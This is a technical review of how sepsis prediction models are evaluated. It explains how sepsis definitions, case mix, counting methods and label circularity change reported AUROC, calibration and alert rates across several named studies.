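A model trained on Sepsis-3 can still rank patients best by SEP-1, because AUROC depends partly on how different the positives look from everyone else. SEP-1 requires at least two SIRS signs, such as fever or a fast pulse, together with organ dysfunction. The model's inputs include vital signs and laboratory results, so a patient with all of these abnormalities at once stands out. Sepsis-3 also includes patients with a suspected infection and a modest rise in SOFA score, who may look much like others on the ward. If a model learns from Sepsis-3 labels to associate abnormal vital signs and organ failure with sepsis, it will tend to give SEP-1 cases its highest scores.

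Timing probably contributes to the differences in AUROC. The median time from arrival to time zero was 5.8 hours for SEP-1, 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3 and 1.7 hours for ASE. SEP-1 patients therefore typically had the most time to deteriorate before the researchers stopped counting the model's scores. Dutta and colleagues didn't test either explanation, although the AUROCs rank in the same order as these delays.

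ASE also differs from Sepsis-3 in its criteria for organ dysfunction, which include a doubling of creatinine and the start of mechanical ventilation. *External validity of Adult Sepsis Event's simplified eSOFA criteria* applied both sets of organ criteria to 1,716 patients hospitalised with an infection in Beijing. Of these, 935 met the Sepsis-3 criterion, 573 met the ASE criteria, and 475 met both. About half of the Sepsis-3 patients therefore did not meet the ASE organ criteria. ASE also requires antibiotics to continue for several days, and data from the first two hours of a visit cannot show whether a patient meets that rule.

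### Who the septic patients are compared with

About 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission. Dutta and colleagues also report the AUROC separately for each type of encounter. The table omits 1,397 obstetric admissions, which included at most one case under any definition.

| Encounters | Number | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
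| All | 198,494 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Emergency visit, not admitted | 135,163 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 (six cases) |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who make up about three-quarters of the Sepsis-3 cases, the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients. AUROC is the share of random pairs, each with one Sepsis-3 patient and one patient without it, in which the model gives the Sepsis-3 patient the higher score. In about 52% of the pairs behind the 0.89, the septic patient was admitted from the emergency department and the other was never admitted. Many of those pairs are easy to rank, since the second patient may have had a minor problem such as a sprained ankle. Both patients were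 admitted from the emergency department in only about 15% of pairs. Those pairs are closer to the problem a ward doctor faces, and the model ranks a quarter of them incorrectly.

ASE shows the effect most clearly. Its overall AUROC is 0.85, but the AUROC is only between 0.60 and 0.69 within the table's three groups of admitted patients, which contain all but seven of the 3,881 ASE cases. The model's overall performance under ASE therefore comes mostly from separating people who need a hospital bed from people who don't.

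The same pattern appears when the researchers sort patients by urgency at triage. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.95 among patients rated "less urgent" and 0.74 among those who needed immediate attention. The AUPRC rose from 0.04 to 0.34 between the same groups because the share with sepsis rose from 0.1% to 18%. When Dutta and colleagues scored individual predictions with an eight-hour horizon, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute this to what they call risk compression, meaning that nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal measurements, so the model has less to tell them apart by.

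This happens outside sepsis too. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites an analysis of a heart-disease model whose AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. A more varied population contains more pairs of patients that are easy to rank. AUROC can still be high when a study is restricted to inpatients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for version 2 of the model among inpatients of four US health systems.

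### Calibration and false alerts

Dutta and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups patients by score, finds the gap between the average predicted risk and the observed share of cases in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, they found an ECE of 0.05 for Sepsis-3, 0.06 for ASE and 0.07 for SEP-1, so calibration was worst for SEP-1, the definition with the best AUROC.

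An average error of five percentage points is large when only 2.9% of encounters met Sepsis-3. A model that gave every patient a score of zero would have a lower ECE, 0.029. The increase from 0.05 to 0.07 is about what we would expect if the scores were too high throughout, because SEP-1 labels 1.7 percentage points fewer encounters as septic. The score isn't meant to be a probability, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk, but a doctor who sees it on a screen may well read it that way.

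To turn scores into alerts, the researchers picked the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, which for Sepsis-3 was a score of 9. About 21% of all encounters reached it. The model flagged 82% of the septic patients, a median of 3.4 hours before time zero. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct, was 11.4%. That is about 4,800 correct alerts and 37,000 false ones, with roughly 220 false alerts a day across the nine hospitals. The PPV was 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for ASE, and the median warning under ASE was only 1.4 hours.

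Van Calster and colleagues advise against choosing a threshold this way. It gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which in effect means acting on anyone whose risk is above average. With an average risk of 2.9%, that makes sense only for a hospital willing to accept 33 false alerts to catch one more case. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more cases. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. At that threshold, the PPV rose to 19.5% and the model caught 69% of cases, but 36% of patients still triggered an alert. No threshold in the study gave a PPV above 50%.

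Dutta and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting the false positives by the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of catching a case. The model showed a benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms are assumed to do little harm. Its net benefit was higher for SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 than for ASE.

### Scores from before the doctors' orders

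A warning is less useful if doctors are already treating the patient for sepsis, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1 but not for Sepsis-3 or ASE.

That result is nearly guaranteed for Sepsis-3, because its time zero in this study is the first culture or antibiotic, and the main analysis had already excluded nearly all later scores for septic patients. SEP-1 sets time zero from SIRS signs and organ dysfunction, which can come after the culture or antibiotic orders, so the cut-off removed scores that the main analysis had kept.

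Using only scores from before the first lactate order made more difference. Doctors order this blood test when they worry that a patient's tissues are short of oxygen, often because they suspect sepsis. With this restriction, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The rise in AUPRC suggests that sepsis was more common in the remaining group, as it would be if the analysis kept only patients who had a lactate order. In that case, at least some of the fall in AUROC is the case-mix effect again, because the analysis leaves out the easy comparisons with healthier patients. The AUROC may also have fallen because the model had been relying on signs that doctors had noticed too.

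Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance didn't degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That fits their results for cultures and antibiotics but is hard to reconcile with their lactate result.

### Comparing AUROCs from different papers

Researchers often present a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 in AUROC as progress. Switching between Cohen's onset rules can alone change AUROC by twice that much, and in Dutta's study the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.14 lower among patients admitted from the emergency department than across all encounters. Because labels called "Sepsis-3" can differ, comparing two models requires the same patients and the same label definition, which in practice means running both models on one dataset.

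Pooling many studies doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) combined 98 models from 36 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.87, and an average of 0.93 for models with labels from diagnosis codes. It concludes that the definitions are "different prediction targets rather than interchangeable labels" and suggests that Sepsis-3 sets a stricter task. The studies above support the first claim well. The review's evidence that Sepsis-3 lowers the AUROC is weaker, since the association was statistically significant in only one of three regressions and almost vanished in the one that combined the most important variables. The average of 0.87 also mixes models that predict the onset of sepsis with models that predict death from it.

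A change of label can also make a model seem to perform worse at a new hospital. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models for surgical patients, describes one whose AUROC was 0.892 in internal testing and 0.782 on data from another hospital. The developers used diagnosis codes as the label in the internal test and Sepsis-3 in the external one. The two AUROCs alone aren't enough to tell whether the drop of 0.11 came from the new patients, the new label or both.

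Results for the Epic model illustrate how comparing AUROCs across sepsis definitions can mislead. Version 1 has the same coefficients everywhere, yet Dutta and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.63 from Wong and colleagues (2021), who used a definition based on SEP-1, and 0.83 from Cull and colleagues (2023), who used diagnosis codes. Comparing the 0.63 with Dutta and colleagues' 0.89 for version 2 would suggest an improvement of 0.26. When Currey and Tarabichi (2025) tested both versions against Sepsis-3 in one hospital's emergency department, the AUROC was 0.77 for version 1 and 0.90 for version 2, an improvement of 0.13.

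## How much does AUROC change with the way predictions are counted?

A model that recalculates its score every hour, or every 15 minutes, can produce hundreds of scores for one patient. To compute an AUROC, researchers must decide which scores to include and which of those to label as positives. This decision changed the AUROC by about 0.14 in a German study and by 0.24 in an American one, with the model, patients and sepsis definition held fixed within each study.

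### Three ways of counting

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, the Charité study, compares three common methods:

- Fixed-horizon evaluation takes one score per patient, from a set number of hours before onset.
- Peak-score evaluation takes each patient's highest score before onset.
- Continuous evaluation, the hourly scoring described earlier, takes every score before onset and treats only those within the prediction horizon as positives.

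Each method needs an onset time, which patients without sepsis don't have, so researchers assign them an end point. One option is the end of the record, which in the Charité study meant discharge or the seventh day. Another is onset matching, which pairs each patient without sepsis with a random septic patient whose time from admission to onset was no longer than the first patient's stay. Researchers then cut off both records the same number of hours after admission.

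Suppose one patient's sepsis begins at hour 18 and another patient leaves at hour 48 without sepsis. With hourly scores and a six-hour horizon, these are the scores that count:

| Method | Septic patient | Other patient, unmatched | Other patient, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | Hour 12 | Hour 42 | Hour 12 |
| Peak score | Highest of hours 0–17 | Highest of hours 0–47 | Highest of hours 0–17 |
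| Continuous | Hours 12–17 positive, hours 0–11 negative | Hours 0–47 negative | Hours 0–17 negative |

If the labelling rule put onset at hour 10 instead, every entry for the septic patient would change, and so would every matched entry.

Comparing unmatched peak scores puts the model at a disadvantage here because the septic patient has fewer scores. If the model produced random numbers, each of the two patients' 66 scores (18 + 48) would be equally likely to be the highest. The septic patient would have the higher peak only 18 times in 66, so a test made up of such pairs would give an AUROC of 0.27. Matching would restore it to 0.5, the correct value for a useless model. If the other patient had gone home after six scores, the same random numbers would give 18/24, or 0.75. The effect is smaller in practice because real scores change slowly from hour to hour.

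The problem with fixed-horizon evaluation is that it gives the model an easy comparison, because at hour 42 the other patient is about to leave and is probably doing well. Even so, 19 of the 22 studies in the review by Moor and colleagues used a horizon evaluation, and only two tested a model as it would run in real time.

### One model in Boston and Berlin

The Charité researchers trained a temporal convolutional network, a neural network that reads measurements in time order, on the Boston data in MIMIC-IV. Each hour it estimated the risk that sepsis would begin within the next six. They then applied it without retraining to the 40,132 stays in BerlinICU. Their main analysis, continuous evaluation without matching, gave an AUROC of 0.84 on MIMIC-IV patients held back from training and 0.67 in Berlin. The other methods gave different results:

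| Method | MIMIC-IV, unmatched | Effect of matching | BerlinICU, unmatched | Effect of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.67 | Very small |
| Fixed horizon | Slightly higher | −0.14 | 0.61 | Very small |
| Peak score | Lower | +0.04 | About 0.67 | +0.08 |

In Berlin, the same model's AUROC on the same patients ranges from 0.61 to about 0.75, depending on the evaluation method. Without matching, fixed-horizon evaluation gives the highest AUROC in the American data and the lowest in the German data. Moving the model to Berlin appears to lower its AUROC by 0.17 under continuous evaluation without matching, 0.11 with matching, and more than 0.2 under fixed-horizon evaluation without matching.

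The researchers attribute the large effect of matching in MIMIC-IV to the hours before discharge. Predicted risk fell markedly as patients without sepsis neared discharge, and matching removes many of these easily classified hours. Peak scores rose with matching in both datasets, as expected from the random-number example. They could rise in Berlin even though septic patients stayed longer there (a median of 2.0 days, against 1.0 for the others), because only the hours before onset count for septic patients, and these can be a small part of the stay.

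The evaluation method can even change which model performs better. At the six-hour horizon, the neural network beat a simple logistic regression in every comparison except fixed-horizon evaluation in Berlin without matching, where the logistic regression did better.

A shorter horizon generally raised the AUROC. On MIMIC-IV, the AUROC one hour before onset was 0.92 under fixed-horizon evaluation and 0.87 under continuous evaluation. The researchers also tested horizons of up to 100 hours as a check, since a model that detects approaching sepsis should find little sign of it four days ahead. On the Berlin data, the AUROC fell towards 0.5, as expected. On MIMIC-IV it stayed well above 0.5, which suggests that the model had partly learned general signs of poor health or practices at the Boston hospital.

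The study also converted the scores into alarms. At a threshold that caught 80% of positives under continuous evaluation, the model in Berlin raised 0.74 alarms an hour per septic patient and 0.55 per patient without sepsis. A unit with 20 patients without sepsis would get 11 false alarms an hour. Silencing each patient's alarms for four hours after the first would cut that to about three. On MIMIC-IV, the rate per patient without sepsis was 0.25 an hour before silencing.

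### The Epic model by patient and by prediction

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a larger gap. They tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalizations, including emergency visits, at three Boston-area hospitals. Clinicians didn't see the model's scores. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 hospitalizations (3.3%).

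The patient-level analysis used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score during the whole stay. The prediction-level analysis used a score for every hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission. Each was the highest score from the previous two hours, paired with whether sepsis began in the next eight. The final AUROC was an average of the hourly AUROCs, with more weight given to hours with more observations.

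| Measure | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV, with alerts at a score of 25 or more | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Other studies of the same model found much smaller gaps. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.89 by encounter and 0.84 by prediction, also with an eight-hour horizon. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs across four health systems of 0.82 to 0.92 by encounter and 0.75 to 0.86 by prediction, with a four-hour horizon.

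The averaging probably explains part of the difference. An AUROC for a single hour compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. In Tuttle's data, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. The model's scores were also highest early on: 13.6% of predictions reached the alert threshold in the first two hours, and no more than 2.9% did afterwards. If researchers pool all predictions, as the other two studies appear to have done, the higher scores in early hours raise the AUROC. Hour-by-hour AUROCs remove this effect, which seems reasonable because a nurse already knows who has just arrived.

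Another possible reason is that both of the other studies used locally trained versions of the model. Tuttle and colleagues also describe their organ criterion as a rise in qSOFA instead of SOFA, so their label may differ. Few cases began late in the stay, which makes the AUROCs for those hours unreliable. Without a pooled AUROC from the same three hospitals, it is hard to say how much each of these matters, and 0.62 shouldn't be read as the model's typical prediction-level result.

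Tuttle and colleagues then simulated muting, in which an alert silences the patient's further alerts for eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and mute the useful ones that would follow. For example, an alert ten hours before onset counts as false under an eight-hour horizon, and it silences further alerts until two hours before onset. But a doctor who responded to that first alert might have kept watching the patient while the later ones were muted, and the AUROC doesn't measure this.

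### Earlier work from Denmark

*The Consequences of the Framing of Machine Learning Risk Prediction Models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Danish study, varied when a model makes its predictions. It used 19,976 admissions to the general wards of one hospital, 6.25% of them with sepsis under Sepsis-3. The study set up the task in four ways and trained a separate gradient-boosting model for each, so the results combine the effects of training and scoring.

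The AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 (the lowest value in the detailed results is 0.74), while the mean average precision, an estimate of the AUPRC, ranged from 0.007 to 0.385. The last column below divides the average precision by the share of positives, which is the value expected from random predictions.

| When the model makes a prediction | Positives to negatives | AUROC | Average precision | Compared with random scores |
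|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before onset, or at a random time for patients without sepsis | 1 to 15 | 0.82 | 0.385 | 6 times |
| Every six hours | 1 to 750 | 0.78 | 0.007 | 5 times |
| Every six hours, once the SOFA score is above 0 | 1 to 483 | 0.74 | 0.009 | 4 times |
| Whenever staff assess the patient with an early-warning score | 1 to 244 | 0.76 | 0.014 | 3 times |

The highest average precision is 55 times the lowest, but most of that difference comes from the share of positives, which differs by a factor of 47. A septic patient contributes one positive and no negatives to the fixed-horizon test. With a prediction every six hours, the same patient contributes at most a few positives, and every long, uneventful stay adds many negatives. The low figures still matter to hospitals, because staff would have to deal with the false alerts from the extra predictions.

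The journal version, *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (2021), repeated the experiment with five algorithms. Extra trees, which averages many randomised decision trees, had the highest AUROC in the fixed-horizon task, at 0.91, but the lowest in each of the other three tasks, including 0.57 with predictions every six hours. A developer who chose by fixed-horizon AUROC would have picked the worst of the five for a system that runs around the clock.

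The fixed-horizon model also used high blood oxygen as a sign of sepsis, which is medically wrong. Lauritsen and colleagues suspect that the way they selected the prediction times caused this. The models for the other three tasks didn't have this error.

### Which method suits which use

Fixed-horizon evaluation tests a model in a way that no hospital can use it, because nobody knows at hour 12 that sepsis will begin at hour 18. The method is still useful for comparing how far ahead models can detect sepsis. Peak-score evaluation suits a hospital that acts once per patient, such as by putting anyone who crosses the threshold on a watch list. Continuous evaluation suits a hospital that sends a nurse to the bedside for every alert. Its PPV is the probability that sepsis will begin within the horizon after an alert.

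There is a good case for scoring by patient, because doctors make decisions about patients and one timely alert may be all they need. In the multicentre study, the researchers chose thresholds that flagged 60% of septic patients at some point before onset. At those thresholds, only 25% to 44% of individual scores in the last four hours before onset were high enough for an alert. A prediction-level analysis counts the rest as misses, even when an earlier alert already warned the doctor.

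Prediction-level results also depend heavily on the horizon. With a four-hour horizon, the PPV in that study was 2% to 4%. When the researchers counted an alert as correct if sepsis began at any later time in the stay, the PPV rose to between 13% and 26%, while the AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. Some of the alerts counted as false with the four-hour horizon were therefore for patients who developed sepsis later in their stay. Tuttle and colleagues favour wider use of prediction-level analysis but accept that such choices make it harder to interpret clinically.

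Patient-level scoring can also be strict. Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning*, counted only the first alarm in each stay, so a model couldn't catch more cases by repeating its alarms. They wanted to reduce alarm fatigue, in which staff start to ignore a system that goes off too often. But under this rule, a patient without sepsis can add only one false alarm to the total, even if the model would have raised 40, so the score leaves out many of the repeated false alarms that cause the fatigue.

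Another weakness is that if any alert before onset counts as a success, so does one that comes days too early to be useful. At Oregon Health & Science University, one of the four health systems in the multicentre study, a quarter of the correctly flagged patients had first crossed the alert threshold more than 81 hours before onset. A doctor who examined one of these patients at that time might well have found no sepsis to treat.

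Tuttle and colleagues also object that patient-level scoring uses knowledge of when sepsis began to choose which scores count. It uses scores from an eight-hour window for septic patients but from the whole stay for everyone else, so the AUROC doesn't match any decision a clinician faces. They argue that this inflates the AUROC, partly because it discards septic patients' false alerts from before the window. Discarding those alerts does inflate the AUROC compared with counting them as errors. Compared with ordinary peak-score evaluation, however, the window can lower a septic patient's highest score but can't raise it, so it can't inflate the AUROC. Their point about length of stay is stronger. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so there was little time for them to receive a high score by chance.

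Researchers can report results from more than one method. *SepsisLens* (2026), which presents a new early-warning model, reports the AUROC for individual predictions with a six-hour horizon and the share of septic stays that had at least one alert before onset. It also reports the median warning time and the average share of time that patients without sepsis spent above the alert threshold. A hospital can use these figures to estimate how many septic patients the model would flag, how early it would flag them, and how often it would interrupt staff with false alarms.

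## Do the models predict illness or reproduce the definition?

Developers compute Sepsis-3 labels from patients' measurements and then usually give the model many of the same measurements as inputs. A model can therefore reach a high AUROC by learning the labelling rule, which doctors already know, without learning anything new about the disease. This problem, which researchers call circularity, is severe when a model detects current sepsis and much weaker, though still present, when it predicts sepsis hours ahead.

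### When the inputs contain the answer

Let x be a patient's measurements, g the labelling rule and y = g(x) the label. Training searches for a function f whose output f(x) matches y as closely as possible. If x includes everything that g uses, the best choice of f is g itself, which has an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC would also be 1 in another hospital, or on simulated patients, as long as g determined the labels there too. This would be true even if g made no medical sense. If g labelled everyone with a platelet count above 300 as septic, a model could learn that rule and reach an AUROC of 1.

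Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, raised this objection against several published sepsis models. They compare the problem to testing the law of the lever on a seesaw. Under this law, two people balance when weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides. A beam balance works by the same law, so using one to weigh the people assumes the law being tested, while using a spring scale avoids this circularity.

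*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) uses the term "defining feature" for an input that also goes into the label. It distinguishes this from a leaking feature, which gives the model information it shouldn't have, such as a measurement from after the time of prediction. A defining feature is legitimate in itself, since a doctor diagnosing sepsis would look at the same creatinine result, but using it both to set the label and to predict it causes a problem.

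### A test for defining features

Hagmann and colleagues designed a test that finds defining features in a dataset. They tried it on about 400,000 measurement points from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. The test uses generalized additive models (GAMs), which predict by adding up a separate curve for each input. Plotting the curves shows what each input contributes, and a flat curve at zero means that the input contributes nothing. They measured how well a GAM fits the labels on a scale from 0%, for a model that always predicts the average, to 100%, for an exact match.

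The test has two steps:

1. Take the inputs that correlate most strongly with the label, fit GAMs to different combinations of them, and pick the combination with the best fit. If several fit equally well, pick the simplest.
2. Add the other inputs back. If their curves go flat, the inputs picked in step 1 are defining features.

The second step is needed because a high correlation doesn't show that an input is part of the rule. When a GAM has several good predictors, each usually contributes to the prediction, but once it has the exact rule, the other inputs add nothing.

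The liver component of the SOFA score shows this most clearly, because it depends only on bilirubin. Without bilirubin, a GAM used two liver enzymes, a clotting test and the platelet count, and had a fit of 26%. With bilirubin added, the fit was 100%, the other four curves went flat, and the bilirubin curve became a staircase with steps at the SOFA cut-offs. *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021), an earlier paper on the same test, had also recovered this staircase. For the kidney component, adding creatinine and urine output raised the fit from 25% to 95%. The fit was below 100% because the kidney score is the worse of the creatinine and urine output scores, and a GAM, which adds up a separate curve for each input, can't express that exactly.

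The test also works on a finished model. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the liver score from 43 inputs, and it was right 97% of the time on test data. They then fitted GAMs to the network's predictions instead of the labels. Including bilirubin raised the fit from 40% to 99%, which showed that the network had learned the rule. A hospital could use this method on a commercial model without seeing its code or training data.

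Next, they replaced every bilirubin value in the test data with the average, so that the trained network could not use it. The network gave a score of 0 for 99.7% of the test data, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share of cases with a true score of 0. It had not learned to recognise a failing liver from the other 42 inputs.

Hagmann and colleagues conclude that such models "will fail catastrophically" when a hospital hasn't taken the defining measurements. The experiment only partly supports this. A second network, trained without bilirubin from the start, also reached just 76%, so the other inputs may have held little information that could replace it. The failure would also be hard to notice in ordinary hospital data. Labelling programs give the liver 0 points when there is no bilirubin result, so the model and the label would both score an untested liver as healthy, whatever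 its condition.

### Half of the definition can be enough

For Sepsis-3, the candidate inputs were whether clinicians suspected an infection, the highest SOFA score of the past 24 hours, and four other measurements, including white cell count and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Without the suspicion of infection, the GAM had a fit of 6%. With suspicion alone, the fit was 98%, and the curves for all the other inputs, including SOFA, went flat.

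SOFA contributed nothing to the sepsis label, even though the label depends on it, because Hagmann and colleagues counted any SOFA score of at least 2 as organ dysfunction. Of the 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had a lower score, so 98% were labelled as sepsis. In this dataset, the Sepsis-3 label in effect recorded whether clinicians suspected an infection. SOFA would probably have mattered more if the label had required a rise of 2 points, because fewer infected patients meet that criterion.

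The GAM with the SOFA score as an input explained only 6% of the variation in the label because it lacked the infection half of the rule. Many early-warning models have a similar gap. The sepsis models in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, for example, use 7 vital signs, 41 laboratory measurements, and the patient's age, sex, height and weight. They can learn the organ half of Sepsis-3 from these inputs, but they have to infer the infection half from signs such as fever, unless clinicians' choice of tests reveals it.

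A model that receives the infection half of the Sepsis-3 definition as an input can get a high AUROC from it alone. Suppose clinicians suspect an infection in every septic patient, as the label requires, and in 20% of the others. A model that outputs 1 for a suspected infection and 0 otherwise ranks each septic patient above 80% of the others and gives the remaining 20% the same score. AUROC counts each tie as half, so the result is 0.80 + 0.20/2 = 0.90. That would look respectable in a published paper, although the model's output only reproduces the clinicians' suspicion.

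### Predicting hours ahead

In all these experiments, the inputs and the label come from the same time. For an early-warning model, the label is g applied to measurements taken hours after the inputs, so knowing g is not enough to determine the label.

Staniek and colleagues, in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, show that forecasting a patient's SOFA score is much harder than calculating the current one. Their fine-tuned language model calculated the current score correctly 98% of the time, but even the best version, which included a separate forecasting network, predicted the next day's score correctly only 24% of the time. That version identified 39% of the patients who would meet Sepsis-3 the next day, and only about a quarter of its sepsis predictions were correct. It could not reliably reproduce the future label even though its inputs included every measurement in the SOFA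 score and whether clinicians suspected an infection.

Hagmann and colleagues believe their conclusions extend to prediction anyway, because a patient's measurements at one time resemble those a few hours later. They didn't test this, but the resemblance is real. In Staniek and colleagues' study, the best version forecast the next day's liver score correctly 94% of the time, compared with 74% for circulation. Bilirubin usually changes slowly, and many patients have a liver score of 0 on both days. Developers strengthen the resemblance when they carry old results forward, because the prediction and the label then use the same result if nobody repeats the blood test in between.

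Because Sepsis-3 requires SOFA to *rise* by 2 points, a model can't predict sepsis by assuming that nothing will change. But it can still learn which patients are close to a cut-off. Suppose one patient's creatinine has gone from 1.0 to 1.9 mg/dL and another's from 2.1 to 3.0. Both values have risen by 0.9. The first patient has gained one SOFA point and will gain a second at 2.0. The second patient started with 2 points for the kidneys and won't gain a third until creatinine reaches 3.5. If both have a suspected infection, a model trained on Sepsis-3 labels should give the first patient a much higher score. That patient may well need attention, but much of the difference between the scores would come from where the 1996 task force happened to put the cut-offs.

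The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial warning system for surgery, forecasts whether a patient's mean arterial pressure will fall below 65 mm Hg. The review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for forecasts 5 to 15 minutes ahead. But in a study of 100 patients, the index had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their *current* blood pressure, so an anaesthetist could have got nearly the same ranking by reading the monitor. The review attributes this correlation to how the developers selected their training data, from which the model mostly learned that current pressure is an important predictor.

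The index may still be useful. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) notes that randomised trials found less hypotension with the index, and that it was unclear whether blood pressure alone could replace it. The equivalent check for a sepsis model would compare it with a simple score for how close each patient already is to gaining 2 SOFA points.

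### Why data from before onset can still overlap with the label

Training only on data from before onset, as most early-warning studies do, reduces circularity. But Sepsis-3 requires both suspected infection and a rise in SOFA score, and researchers can set onset at either event. If onset is the time of suspicion (H2), the SOFA score may have risen up to 48 hours earlier. In that case, the inputs already include the organ dysfunction, and the model only needs to predict that a clinician will order a culture or antibiotics. If onset is the SOFA rise (H1), the orders may come first, and the inputs may already include evidence of suspected infection if the model uses medication data. Only setting onset at whichever event comes first (H3) keeps both out of the inputs.

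This overlap may add little to the AUROC, since H3 was only slightly harder to predict once Cohen and colleagues applied the same exclusions under all three rules.

Even H3 doesn't completely separate the inputs from the label, because the label also depends on the patient's earlier condition. Moor and colleagues note that a SOFA rise at the end of the usual search window can depend on measurements from 72 hours before. Since SOFA uses the worst values of the preceding 24 hours, the label can depend on values from up to 96 hours before. These early values set the baseline, and a patient with a low baseline has more room to gain 2 points. A developer could remove all such data from the inputs, but sepsis tends to begin early in a stay, so few septic patients would have any data left. Moor and colleagues suspect that strict separation is virtually impossible.

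They also observed in 2021 that nobody had measured how much circularity matters in sepsis prediction. Hagmann and colleagues have since measured it for inputs and labels from the same time. For predictions several hours ahead, the evidence is indirect, and some of the best comes from attempts to avoid circularity.

### Removing the overlap

One remedy is to remove the defining features from the inputs. For Sepsis-3, a developer would have to drop blood pressure, creatinine, platelets, bilirubin, blood oxygen and the patient's level of consciousness. These are among the measurements a doctor would most want a warning system to watch. The remaining inputs would also include partial substitutes, such as blood urea, which tends to rise with creatinine when the kidneys fail. Without creatinine and urine output, the GAM of Hagmann and colleagues still explained 25% of the variation in the kidney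 score.

The alternative is to keep the inputs and use a label that isn't computed from them. Schamoni and colleagues asked the senior doctors of the Mannheim unit to record each day whether they thought each patient had sepsis, using their own judgement instead of strictly following the guidelines. Pairs of doctors who rated the same patients agreed almost perfectly. The doctors' labels agreed only weakly with computed Sepsis-3 labels (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement), so a model couldn't predict the doctors' labels well just by learning the Sepsis-3 rule.

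Schamoni and colleagues trained models on 200 patients with sepsis and 420 without. The best one had an AUROC of 0.84 four hours before onset, 0.82 at twelve hours and 0.67 at twenty-four. They cite an AUROC of 0.83 for a model that predicted Sepsis-3 labels a similar time before onset. The AUROC was not clearly lower with the doctors' labels, although one would expect it to be if published models achieved most of their AUROC by reproducing the definition. This is reassuring, but it comes from a single small study with its own scoring method, and the researchers say the figures are not directly comparable.

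Their simplest model also contradicted the SOFA score in two places. It treated a *high* platelet count and *low* creatinine as signs of coming sepsis, whereas SOFA gives points for low platelets and high creatinine. Schamoni and colleagues suggest biological explanations, such as platelets amplifying the inflammatory response. The model clearly wasn't reproducing SOFA, but it is less clear that its weights reveal something about sepsis, because related inputs can reverse each other's weights. For example, the model also included the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine, so the weight for creatinine doesn't show its full effect.

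Moor and colleagues object that doctors' labels may also be indirectly circular, since doctors look at the same vital signs and blood tests before deciding. The labels are imprecise about time too, because the doctors filled in the questionnaire once a day, at around 2 p.m. *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy* (2022), a later study that used these labels, placed onset at 2 a.m., the middle of the preceding 24 hours. The true onset could be up to 12 hours earlier or later, so a prediction "four hours before onset" might come eight hours after sepsis began.

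### Forecasting the measurements and then applying the rule

*Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare* (Staniek, Fracarolli et al., 2024) proposes keeping Sepsis-3 but leaving it out of training. The model forecasts 131 clinical variables for the next 24 hours from the previous 24. An ordinary program then calculates the SOFA score from the forecasts and applies the Sepsis-3 rule. The model isn't trained on sepsis labels, so it can't learn to reproduce them. A doctor can see which organ is forecast to fail and check the forecast against the next blood test. A hospital can also change the onset rule or use a different score without retraining the model, as long as the forecasts include the necessary variables.

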